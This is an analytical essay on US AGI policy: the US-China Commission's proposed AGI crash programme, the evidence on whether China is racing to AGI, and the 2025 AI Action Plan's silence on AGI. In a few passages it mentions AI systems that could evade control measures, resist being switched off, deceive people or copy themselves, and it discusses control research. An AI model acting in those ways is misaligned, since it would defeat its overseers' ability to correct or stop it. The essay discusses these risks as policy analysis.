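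The comparison with insurance is flawed because a public American programme to reach AGI first could persuade Chinese leaders to start their own, whereas buying a fire policy doesn't normally make a fire more likely. Lovely compared the proposal to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped justify a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

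Kuiken's argument is also hard to test, because if a lack of evidence is a reason to assume the worst, no intelligence finding could count against the programme. Decisions under uncertainty still require rough estimates of how likely a Chinese AGI effort is, how much an American programme would improve the odds of being first, and what harm the programme might do. The recommendation includes none of them. A small chance of a Chinese victory could justify a crash programme if the programme were safe and Beijing ignored it, but would justify much less if the programme provoked a rival or produced a system that nobody could control.

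### What the Commission did with the fear of losing control

Another objection is that the recommendations never mention AI safety. This is true of the six from the technology chapter, where the subject would be most expected. Besides AGI, those six deal with biotechnology, Chinese robots and power equipment, internet-connected devices, Chinese investors' seats on company boards, and quantum technology. The AGI programme has no provision for testing its systems, no requirement that people be able to control them, and no point at which anyone should pause. When the commissioners wrote about safety elsewhere, they meant the safety of consumer goods, medical devices and shipping.

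The Commission saw intelligent machines as a security concern when China controlled them. It recommended that Congress consider restricting or banning imports of autonomous humanoid robots from Chinese-controlled companies. It raised no comparable concern about an American AGI in its recommendations.

Congress's instruction to study China does little to explain why the Commission left out AI safety. A programme to build AGI is also a long way from the economic relationship with China, and the Commission proposed one anyway. The risks of AGI were not obscure either, since Gladstone AI and the Senate working group had both raised them earlier that year.

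An Axios reporter said some people think AGI could be dangerous because humans could lose control of it, and asked whether the commissioners thought the concern was real and how they had factored it in. Kuiken answered that he would rather the US government had the capability: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He then said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them.

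Kuiken was asked whether people could control the system, but the first part of his answer addresses security instead, by choosing which government should own it. Ownership matters a great deal if the system obeys its owner, but if it doesn't, an American AGI is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and getting it sooner brings the danger forward. The second part of his answer acknowledges the control problem but leaves it until after the race has begun. In the published version, he didn't describe anything the Commission had done to take the risk into account, which was half of the question, though Axios condensed the interview and he may have said more.

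When asked next about regulation, Schriver said he thought the administration was not "completely allergic" to rules in such a field, and that the lack of them didn't worry him yet. He would be more concerned if Americans were complacent "as China surged ahead". In both answers the commissioners accepted that AI could be dangerous but considered falling behind a greater danger.

### How good is the Manhattan Project analogy?

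The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The analogy is closest on procurement priority. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, obtained the power to use AAA, the top wartime procurement rating, which did for him roughly what a DX rating would do for AI companies. But he kept it mainly for emergencies and used lower ratings for routine purchases, whereas the Commission wanted the top rating for AI items in general.

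The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on secrecy. The government hid that project so well that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. The Commission proposed its programme in a public report, followed by press interviews, and the companies it wanted to hire announce their models publicly. Openly declaring a race gives the rival a reason to speed up, which Groves tried hard to avoid. The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not last long, though. Spies inside it passed designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

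Kuiken defended the analogy by saying that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were "all contracts with industry". This is partly true, since the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford. But the government was the only customer for an atomic bomb, so it decided what DuPont made and when the work was finished. AI companies have millions of other customers and enormous private funding. RAND put the planned investment in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, at $100 billion to $500 billion. The entire Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or somewhat more than $30 billion in today's money. A government that joined this market as one buyer among many would have far less control over the technology than Groves had, unless it took over the companies or attached strict conditions to its contracts, neither of which the Commission proposed.

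The history of the Manhattan Project's rival, Germany, is more awkward for the Commission. Scientists urged Washington to build the bomb because they feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would get it first. But the German authorities decided against an industrial-scale effort in 1942, and Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that German research had not gone far. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then because the original reason for it no longer held. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan.

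Kuiken could say that the Americans were right to act in 1942, because they could not have known how little the Germans had done. A critic could answer that a crash programme, once started, continues even after the threat that justified it turns out to be small. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that anyone who starts such a programme under uncertainty should decide in advance what evidence would end it, which the Commission's proposal did not do.

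The wartime scientists also took at least one extreme safety concern seriously. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before anyone tested a bomb, his colleagues did the calculations and satisfied themselves that it would not. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for AGI. A programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would therefore have needed to fund research into the question, but the Commission asked only for contracts and priority ratings.

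### What happened afterwards

By the end of 2025, Congress had neither created nor funded the proposed programme to acquire AGI. In February 2025, commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials, and Axios reported that Congress was focused mainly on its budget bill. The nearest thing to a new Manhattan Project was the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme that the White House launched that November.

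The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* came out the same month. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the report's first priority was a single agency for export controls and sanctions. Another proposal would let Chinese customers rent advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them. None of the published priorities The Tribune describes was a programme to build AGI. The commissioners put one of the ten recommendations, on the race with China in AI and other advanced technologies, in a classified annex, so they may have returned to the idea of an AGI programme there.

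The Commission publicly applied the language of the race to quantum computing as well, calling for a "Quantum First" national goal by 2030 and warning that the consequences could be irreversible if China gained the first-mover advantage. Kuiken had made nearly the same case for AGI a year earlier. This suggests that the Commission has a standard argument for being first, which it can apply to whichever technology seems most urgent, and that AGI topped the 2024 list partly because of one member's initiative.

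The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's research paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key AI concepts. Its main argument, though, is about a competition won by whoever uses AI most widely, which the first country to reach AGI could still lose. Chinese companies put open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, to work in factories, and the factories generate data that competitors can't obtain. Because such models need less computing power to run, *Two Loops* warns that China could build an advantage this way even if American controls succeeded in limiting the training of its largest models.

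The most recent report appeared on 18 November 2026, by which time Schriver had become chair and Kuiken vice chair. The AI chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), "Silicon to Sovereignty", concerns China's bid to control every layer of the technology, from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes two AI proposals among the 30 recommendations, and neither is about AGI. One would make exporters certify that selling advanced AI chips to China won't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The same worry about scarce supplies lay behind the DX rating, but this proposal would address it through export law.

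The other proposal would require independent assessments and time-limited permits before anyone in the United States used Chinese open models for certain purposes, including critical infrastructure and work with sensitive personal data. Radio Free Asia calls these assessments 安全评估, where 安全 can mean either safety or security. The concern here is security, since the stated risks are to data and computer networks. The Commission's proposal for an American AGI programme, made two years earlier, did not include any tests.

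The Commission had also become more confident about the American lead. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, says the Commission still sees a significant gap in computing power between the two countries and attributes it mainly to American export restrictions. The Commission also found that Chinese companies had partly got around these restrictions by using Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. If a shortage of chips is holding China back, tightening the controls is a cheaper way to stay ahead than a crash programme, which may help explain why the commissioners' proposals moved in that direction.

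## Is China racing to AGI?

The US-China Commission published little evidence that China was racing to AGI, but the claim could still be true. It combines three claims: that China wants to lead the world in AI, that its leaders are aiming at AGI, and that it is close enough to get there before the United States. Each could be true without the others. For example, a government could want AGI badly and still be years behind.

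American officials rarely distinguish a race to AGI from a broader AI race with China. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) opened a June discussion of AI with clips of two cabinet members. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described dominance instead, saying that China was second and "trailing substantially" and that his government wanted to keep the lead. Neither mentioned AGI in the clips.

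### China's wish to lead in AI

There is strong evidence that China is trying to lead the world in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In March 2026 the legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new plan. He also points to the new plan's military metaphors and its call to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition".

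Leading in AI can mean different things, though. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that Beijing promised "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Euclera's English translation of the plan, *15th Five Year Plan*, probably renders the same phrase as "unconventional measures". There, the phrase applies to a list that begins with integrated circuits and machine tools and includes basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI needs chips and software, but AI itself isn't on the list. Where the plan does mention gaining an advantage in AI, the goal is to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", which means leading in the use of the technology.

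### What Chinese officials have written about AGI

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025, presents a debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that after the 2017 plan Beijing concentrated on narrow uses such as facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. The AI "megaproject" of those years had about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

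The official text that best supports the view that China is racing to AGI dates from April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In it, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term "artificial general intelligence" before.

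Later events make the statement look less dramatic. Party newspapers often explain the leadership's decisions, and a couple of months later an article in People's Daily explained this one. Its author contrasted specialised AI with AI that can do many tasks, and said the second kind was in its early stages. The industry ministry then made the Politburo's term a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

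The State Council issued the most detailed national policy, its opinion on the "AI Plus" initiative (2025), in August 2025. Its main targets are for adoption. More than 70 percent of users should have new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Local governments have copied these targets. Chongqing's AI development plan (2026), issued on 31 July, repeats the 90 percent target for 2030 and adds a target of 250 billion yuan for the core industry. None of these targets requires AI that can match a person at most things, and a laboratory could build such AI without contributing to any of them.

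The 15th Five-Year Plan includes the Politburo's term. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. If that is right, neither the 2017 plan nor the AI Plus policy mentioned it. But the mention is only half a sentence long, and translators disagree about what it means.

### One clause, two readings

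The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean general-purpose AI, which already exists. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of having many uses.

*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an online forum, reproduces the sentence in Chinese. The drafters encourage innovation in several kinds of AI, such as agents and robots, and then add 探索通用人工智能发展路径. At least four English versions of those words are in circulation:

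| Translator | English version |
|---|---|
| Euclera | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" |
| The forum post | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |
| Paul Triolo, in DigiChina (paraphrase) | "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence |

In Triolo's wording, the Chinese state has made human-level AI a national research goal, and an American official could quote the line as proof of a race. In Costigan's, the state wants more versatile software, which would give that official little to quote. Euclera also has "actively exploring", where the Chinese clause contains only the word for "explore".

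Other Chinese writers use *tongyong rengong zhineng* for both AGI and general-purpose AI, so their usage doesn't settle the matter. Miao and colleagues (2024), in *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, gloss it in English as "Artificial general intelligence, AGI". An undated text from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research must also mean AGI, since it puts the real thing perhaps ten or even twenty years away. State media sometimes use "artificial general intelligence" too, as China Daily does in *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024), which reports what experts told a Shanghai conference. But China Electronics News (2024), an industry newspaper, said in June that AI had already entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, "represented by large models". That claim is false if the phrase means AGI, but unremarkable if it means general-purpose AI.

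The philosopher Liu Yongmou, in *The Complex Faces of Artificial General Intelligence*, complains that technical writers don't define the term consistently, and urges policymakers to examine such talk carefully. The ambiguity can also mislead researchers. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, began their search for Chinese statements about extreme risks with this phrase, which they call the most common Chinese term for general AI. They read what they found, so the ambiguity did not mislead them, but anyone who only counted hits would overestimate how much Chinese officials discuss AGI.

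The plan's wording favours reading the clause as a reference to something close to AGI. The clause is about exploring pathways, which would be unnecessary for a technology already on sale. The next sentence in Euclera's translation calls for "general-purpose large language models" to be developed in coordination with industry models. It treats them as existing products, so the drafters seem to have had something further off in mind in the clause before. The section on brain science also proposes building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which again sounds like research into something new.

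Even on that reading, the commitment is small. The clause includes no date, budget or responsible agency. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, did not mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing over the longer term but not urgent. The clause's treatment of AGI resembles that of the American NSCAI, which listed "more general" AI among its research frontiers in 2021.

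### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, made the best-known argument against the American account in his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He concludes that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance through it, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

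*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on what the strong version of the story assumes, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond a certain point the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. He finds it plausible that AI development could reach such a point, but he objects that Chinese leaders are not behaving as though they believed it.

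Rendall and colleagues agree, and add that they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They suspect that some Americans sincerely believe in the race and that others exaggerate it, noting that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The companies' interest in the claim is a reason to check it carefully, but doesn't make it false, so testing it requires evidence from China.

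Part of that evidence is a five-year, 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) programme for AI that the Bank of China announced in January 2025. ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that the programme covers the whole industry, from chips and data to robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft, and that cautious state banks will manage it. The believer answers that the bank's chairman gave priority to computing centres, which AGI research would also need. These descriptions can both be accurate, but neither shows that the money is for AGI.

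China's attitude to foreign chips is better evidence of whether it is racing. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast from July 2026, the host Jordan Schneider said that Beijing doesn't really want American chips, even when Washington offers them, because it would rather make Chinese companies develop their own. Refusing the chips would be foolish for a government that expected AGI within a few years and thought the winner would dominate the world, but it makes sense for one that expects a long contest and worries more about depending on its rival.

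Speaking in Shanghai that month, President Xi Jinping firmly endorsed open-source AI. Americans can use open models too, so releasing the best ones is an odd way to seek a decisive advantage. Schneider and his colleagues thought that Chinese officials see AI as a "normal technology", something like the internet, and want to spread it as widely and cheaply as possible. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that the five-year plan prioritizes broad deployment.

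China could, however, be pursuing AGI in secret. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", but ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington. A secret programme would be hard to hide for long, because it would need a great many scarce chips in one place and many of the country's best researchers.

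### The case that this is changing

Chinese companies are much more open about pursuing AGI than their government is. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, says his company is researching superintelligence and how to control it. These are start-ups, but the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, also calls AGI his company's ultimate goal. He defines it as AI that can do more than 80 percent of what people can, a lower standard than most. On 10 January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. Leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke there, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

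NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who cite that report as a contrast to their own view, still judged a year later that China "does not yet appear bent on racing".

Companies and the state are also less separate than the sceptics sometimes imply. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has had AGI as its mission since its founding in 2020. According to its brochure *Towards Artificial General Intelligence*, the institute's director, the computer scientist Zhu Songchun, set up special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021. In 2023 the institute and Peking University founded a national key laboratory for AGI, and the education ministry supported a training programme. In 2024 the Beijing city government's work report mentioned the institute's "Tong Tong", a simulated little girl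 that the brochure presents as the world's first general intelligent agent.

Some Chinese officials support research that explicitly aims at AGI. But Zhu's institute works on vision, cognition and robotics as well as machine learning, and one such laboratory among many does not amount to a national race to AGI. Nothing in the Chinese record up to 2026 resembles the programme the Commission proposed for the United States.

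Chinese experts also disagree among themselves. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that the best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to reach it. A 2026 article in a Chinese computing journal, *通用人工智能是发展AI的主要方向吗?* ("Is artificial general intelligence the main direction for the development of AI?"), largely answers no. It recommends "trustworthy and usable AI" as the main goal, with specialised systems developed alongside AGI in data centres.

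Another argument that China is racing to AGI is that prominent Chinese scientists worry about losing control of AI, which they would hardly do if they thought advanced AI was impossible. Wasil and Durgin quote a paper in which Peking University computer scientists warn that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default, and a standards committee that told companies to be careful with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. This shows that Chinese officials are aware of the idea of very advanced AI. But people who take the danger seriously may just as well want to slow down as to race.

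The evidence partly supports the claim that China is aiming at AGI. Several leading Chinese companies are pursuing it, and parts of the state fund research towards it. The national leadership has endorsed exploring the subject, but has organised its policy around AI adoption and self-reliance.

### How far behind is China?

Whether China could reach AGI first depends on its computing power and the quality of its models, and its progress has differed between the two.

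Chinese models had come closer to American ones by the summer of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a few weeks after Bessent said China was substantially behind. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk said that American models had seemed to be pulling away in quality and size in the preceding months, until Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 shattered "that illusion". But Schneider ranked Kimi K3 below Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, and thought the difference marked an important threshold. These are informed opinions, but one popular release can change such opinions quickly, as DeepSeek's did in January 2025.

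China's weakness in computing power is easier to document, partly because Chinese sources admit it. On 7 August 2026, China Electronics News (2026) listed an inadequate supply of computing power among the obstacles facing the country's AI industry and conceded that some of the industry's technologies were still trying to catch up. The Commission also still saw a significant gap that November.

Spending figures, though older, show the difference in scale between Chinese and American companies. In early 2025 Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, for cloud and AI infrastructure. ChinaTalk calls this the largest such investment by a private Chinese company. In 2024 alone, Amazon spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion.

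China also uses its hardware less efficiently. It added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they went to many small data centres, many of which stood partly idle. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina in March 2026, cites a Chinese state-backed think tank's estimate that cloud utilisation is about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. Government agencies and state companies tend to run their own machines, though large cloud companies would get more work out of the same chips. The five-year plan is meant to correct this by pooling computing power nationally. It also orders feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters, so as of March 2026 the planners had not committed to building any.

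Computing power matters after a model is trained as well as during training. If two countries have AI systems that do AI research equally well, but one has enough chips to run 100,000 copies and the other can run only 10,000, the first will probably make faster progress from then on. A narrow gap between models may therefore understate how far behind the country with fewer chips is.

How much this helps the United States depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, China has little time to build the chip factories it lacks and seems unlikely to be first. If it takes the ten or twenty years that the Tsinghua institute suggested, today's gap is a poor guide to who will lead at the end, and China could close it sooner with stolen secrets or more efficient methods. This is a problem for advocates of a crash programme, because the American lead is safest in the scenario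 where speed matters most. They can still reply that even a small risk of losing is too much, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't support the claim that China is about to get there first.

### Could an American race create a Chinese one?

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it "may feel compelled to do so" if the American account of a race takes hold. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Washington announces that it will build AGI first, perhaps only to be safe. Chinese leaders can't tell how close the Americans are or what they would do with AGI, and they read American writers who expect the winner to disarm everyone else. Waiting then looks dangerous, so Beijing starts its own programme, which American officials cite as proof that they were right.

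Chinese technology policy reacts to American policy. Triolo observes that Beijing wrote its previous five-year plan before Washington imposed sweeping restrictions on chip exports, and treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation. The 2026 plan discusses bottlenecks and control over critical technologies. Schaefer likewise traces the new emphasis on efficient computing to the export restrictions. American pressure pushed China towards self-reliance in chips rather than towards AGI.

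There is also some evidence against the warning. The Commission publicly called for a race to AGI in November 2024, and American companies had been announcing the same goal for years. Sixteen months later, Chinese planners gave AGI half a sentence. Talk alone has apparently not been enough to provoke them. This is a weak test, because Congress never created the proposed programme, and Rendall and colleagues note that Washington was inconsistent, loosening some chip controls while talking about winning. Chinese leaders may have concluded that the Americans weren't fully serious. A large, funded American programme would be a much stronger signal.

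A frightening new model could have the same effect without any American programme. Schneider thought Beijing's relaxed view of AI might be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", and that the government would change course if it saw something alarming. A colleague described a scenario in which the state takes control of a leading laboratory and keeps its best model for government use. The podcast's team put the chance of that at about 15 percent.

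ChinaTalk suggested that if China began racing to AGI, the government or large investors would radically concentrate resources and change their public language at the same time. The five-year plan makes the concentration of resources fairly easy to watch for, since planners are still studying whether to build very large computing clusters. If they built one and gave it to a single laboratory to pursue AGI, sceptics would have to reconsider their view that China is not racing.

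## Does the 2025 AI Action Plan talk about AGI?

*America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI. The full text, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, does not contain "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". Neither does the White House's summary of the same title on the government's AI website. By comparison, China's planners gave the subject half a sentence in March 2026.

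People who follow AI policy quickly noticed that the plan doesn't mention AGI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, begins by welcoming the fact that the plan "omits three letters: AGI". In *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, the AI policy newsletter Transformer says the plan "conspicuously avoids" the subject.

The 2025 AI Action Plan puts more weight on beating rivals than almost any other official text. Like the security memorandum of October 2024, it is evidence that officials can care intensely about staying ahead without writing about AGI.

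### What the race is for

The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means American chips, models and applications that other countries build on. A country could win this race even if nobody ever built AGI, and the first country to build AGI could still lose if most of the world used another country's products. The plan compares this race to the space race, though a contest for market share has no definite endpoint like the moon landing.

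Executive Order 14179, the January 2025 order on American dominance, called for the plan. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the order's aims of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, all of which the plan repeats almost word for word. But the plan adds the idea of a race, describing the order as a call to retain dominance "in this global race". It also presents dominance as something still to be achieved, whereas the order's aim was to sustain it.

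Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was one of the plan's three signatories. In *AI've Got a Plan* (Kratsios, 2025), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, he attributed the urgency to America's shrinking lead, which he said was comfortable in 2020 but had begun to narrow by 2024. He also said that getting other countries to adopt American AI was as critical to leadership as having the best frontier models. His written statement does not mention AGI either.

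Much of the AI Action Plan is about getting people to use AI that already exists. The plan identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main bottleneck, and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. The web summary adds that growth and jobs ultimately come from the uses of a technology. This emphasis on adoption is closer to China's AI Plus policy, which sets adoption targets, than to the crash programme that the US-China Commission proposed eight months earlier.

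The plan leaves building AI to private companies. The Commission wanted suppliers to fill AI companies' orders first. The plan instead proposes agreements with cloud companies that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

### The terms that appear where AGI might have

The Action Plan mostly refers to the best present and future AI as "frontier" models or systems, and in places as "the most powerful AI systems in the world", which it says America "must have". Both terms are relative, since the most powerful system in the world might still be far below human level at most things.

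The plan comes closest to discussing AGI in a passage on basic research. It describes large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as a paradigm shift, and says that future breakthroughs "may similarly transform what is possible with AI". It then recommends investment in "new and transformative paradigms". This recommendation doesn't commit the government to anything resembling human-level machines, though a reader who expects AGI could take it as a discreet reference. A method that made today's AI a hundred times cheaper would also count as a transformative paradigm.

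Similarly, the section on secure data centres cites the "vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future" as a reason to build data centres that a hostile state can't break into. The plan doesn't say how far those capabilities might go, and the case for security doesn't depend on it.

The plan's promise to workers is harder to reconcile with AGI. The plan says AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it", but AGI could replace a great many workers, whatever the government preferred. The plan seems less certain than this promise suggests, because it also calls for the Labor Department to prepare for "a range of potential AI impact levels" and to pay for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI.

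### The safety passages and the reasons for them

The law firm Goodwin (2025) counted one use of the word "safety" in the plan. It appears in "safety-critical", in a passage about cybersecurity. Several sections still deal with dangerous or unreliable AI, but in other terms. The plan assigns many of the tasks in these sections to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department had given CAISI that name the month before the plan came out, and it was previously called the AI Safety Institute.

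| Subject | Main recommendations | Reason given | Kind of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | A research programme led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and a hackathon to test AI systems | Unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake | Safety |
| Evaluation of frontier models | Tests by CAISI and other agencies, in partnership with developers, for cyber and weapons risks | American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have | Security |
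| Biosecurity | Screening of orders and customers by companies that make DNA | Malicious people could use AI to make dangerous pathogens | Security |
| Incident response | Adding AI to existing emergency plans in government and industry | AI systems may fail and disrupt critical services | Mostly safety |

Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its outputs. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when conditions change or someone tries to trick it. Safety researchers often use "control" to mean measures that would stop an AI system from doing harm even if it were trying to get round them. The plan doesn't define the word, so DARPA could interpret it that way or more loosely.

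This research is just as useful when the reason for it is military, because generals and safety researchers both need to know what a model will do before they rely on it. But the reason could affect how officials use the results. A general wants a system reliable enough to deploy, while someone who fears losing control also wants to know when to stop. The plan includes no guidance on what should happen if researchers find that a model can't be made controllable.

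The argument for testing frontier models is the most interesting of the four because it turns rivalry into a reason to look for dangers in American products. Suppose CAISI finds that a new American model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If America is ahead, officials can expect a hostile state to have a similar model before long, and they have some time to prepare. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, puts this section first among the things to be excited about.

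The argument has two limits. It works only while America leads, since a country in second place learns little about its rival's next model by testing its own. It also directs attention to what an enemy could do with a model. The plan lists cyberattacks, several kinds of weapon and "novel security vulnerabilities", but it leaves out two things the Biden memorandum had also wanted tested, which were whether a model could act maliciously by itself and whether it could automate the development of other dangerous models. The plan does ask CAISI to look for "malicious behavior", but in adversaries' AI systems, where the main worry is a back door hidden by a foreign developer.

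The plan is firmest on biosecurity. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify the customers, and it calls for enforcement rather than voluntary commitments. The plan mostly aims to reduce regulation, but this would be a new rule. It would apply to laboratories and their suppliers and give AI developers no new duties.

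The plan's section on incident response relies less than any other on the threat of an enemy. It starts from the possibility that AI systems will simply fail, and recommends planning to limit the damage. Most of its measures extend the procedures that agencies already follow after a cyberattack. These would be a good start if a hospital's diagnostic software stopped working, but would help much less with a system that resisted being switched off.

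The introduction includes one broader commitment, to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which could include loss of control. The recommendations that follow deal mainly with weapons, hacking and theft.

### The passages that remove rules

The plan's first recommendations aim to remove regulation. The White House budget office would work with every federal agency to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The plan also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, to check whether they rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

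The plan also calls for agencies to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend discretionary money on AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, connects this with a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, which had failed in Congress after pushback. The plan says the federal government should not interfere with states' "prudent laws" but doesn't explain how to judge whether a law is prudent. A state that wanted to require safety testing couldn't tell from the plan whether it would lose money.

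These passages conflict with the safety passages less than they appear to, because the safety measures mostly assign research and testing to government agencies, while the deregulatory measures relieve companies of obligations. Nothing in the plan would prevent a developer from releasing a frontier model that did badly on every one of CAISI's tests. Transformer similarly complained that an "evaluations ecosystem" is useful only if companies evaluate their models, which they were not obliged to do.

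The plan asks CAISI to test for weapons risks, and also gives it the political task of examining Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". AI safety researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its makers intend, while here it means agreement with a party line. It is reasonable for a government to study censorship in widely used models, but this work uses the same evaluators as the tests for dangerous abilities.

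The plan also recommends removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk management framework of CAISI's parent agency. CSET points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

### Why the word might be missing

Dean Ball, who spent four months as an adviser in Kratsios's office, was the main drafter. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview published after he left, he said he "held the pen" for most of the process. The text was about three-quarters finished by late April 2025. Each agency then commented on the parts that concerned it, and all the White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before it came out. Kratsios signed the plan, along with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Ball may never have written "AGI", or someone above him may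 have taken it out.

The drafters had certainly seen the term AGI. The Foundation for American Innovation, for example, had given the unusual nature of AGI as one of three reasons for having a plan. So they probably left the term out deliberately, though the evidence for why is indirect.

**Doubt about AGI.** The best evidence for this explanation comes from Sacks. On 9 August, 17 days after the plan appeared, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, he disputed the prediction of a "rapid take-off", an intelligence explosion that leaves one model far ahead of the rest. He argued that instead the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming more specialised.

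Sacks's observations were evidence that no take-off had happened by August 2025. They are weaker evidence about whether one could happen later, since competitors might look evenly matched until one pulled ahead. He made some allowance for this, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports. AGI could also arrive gradually, without a take-off.

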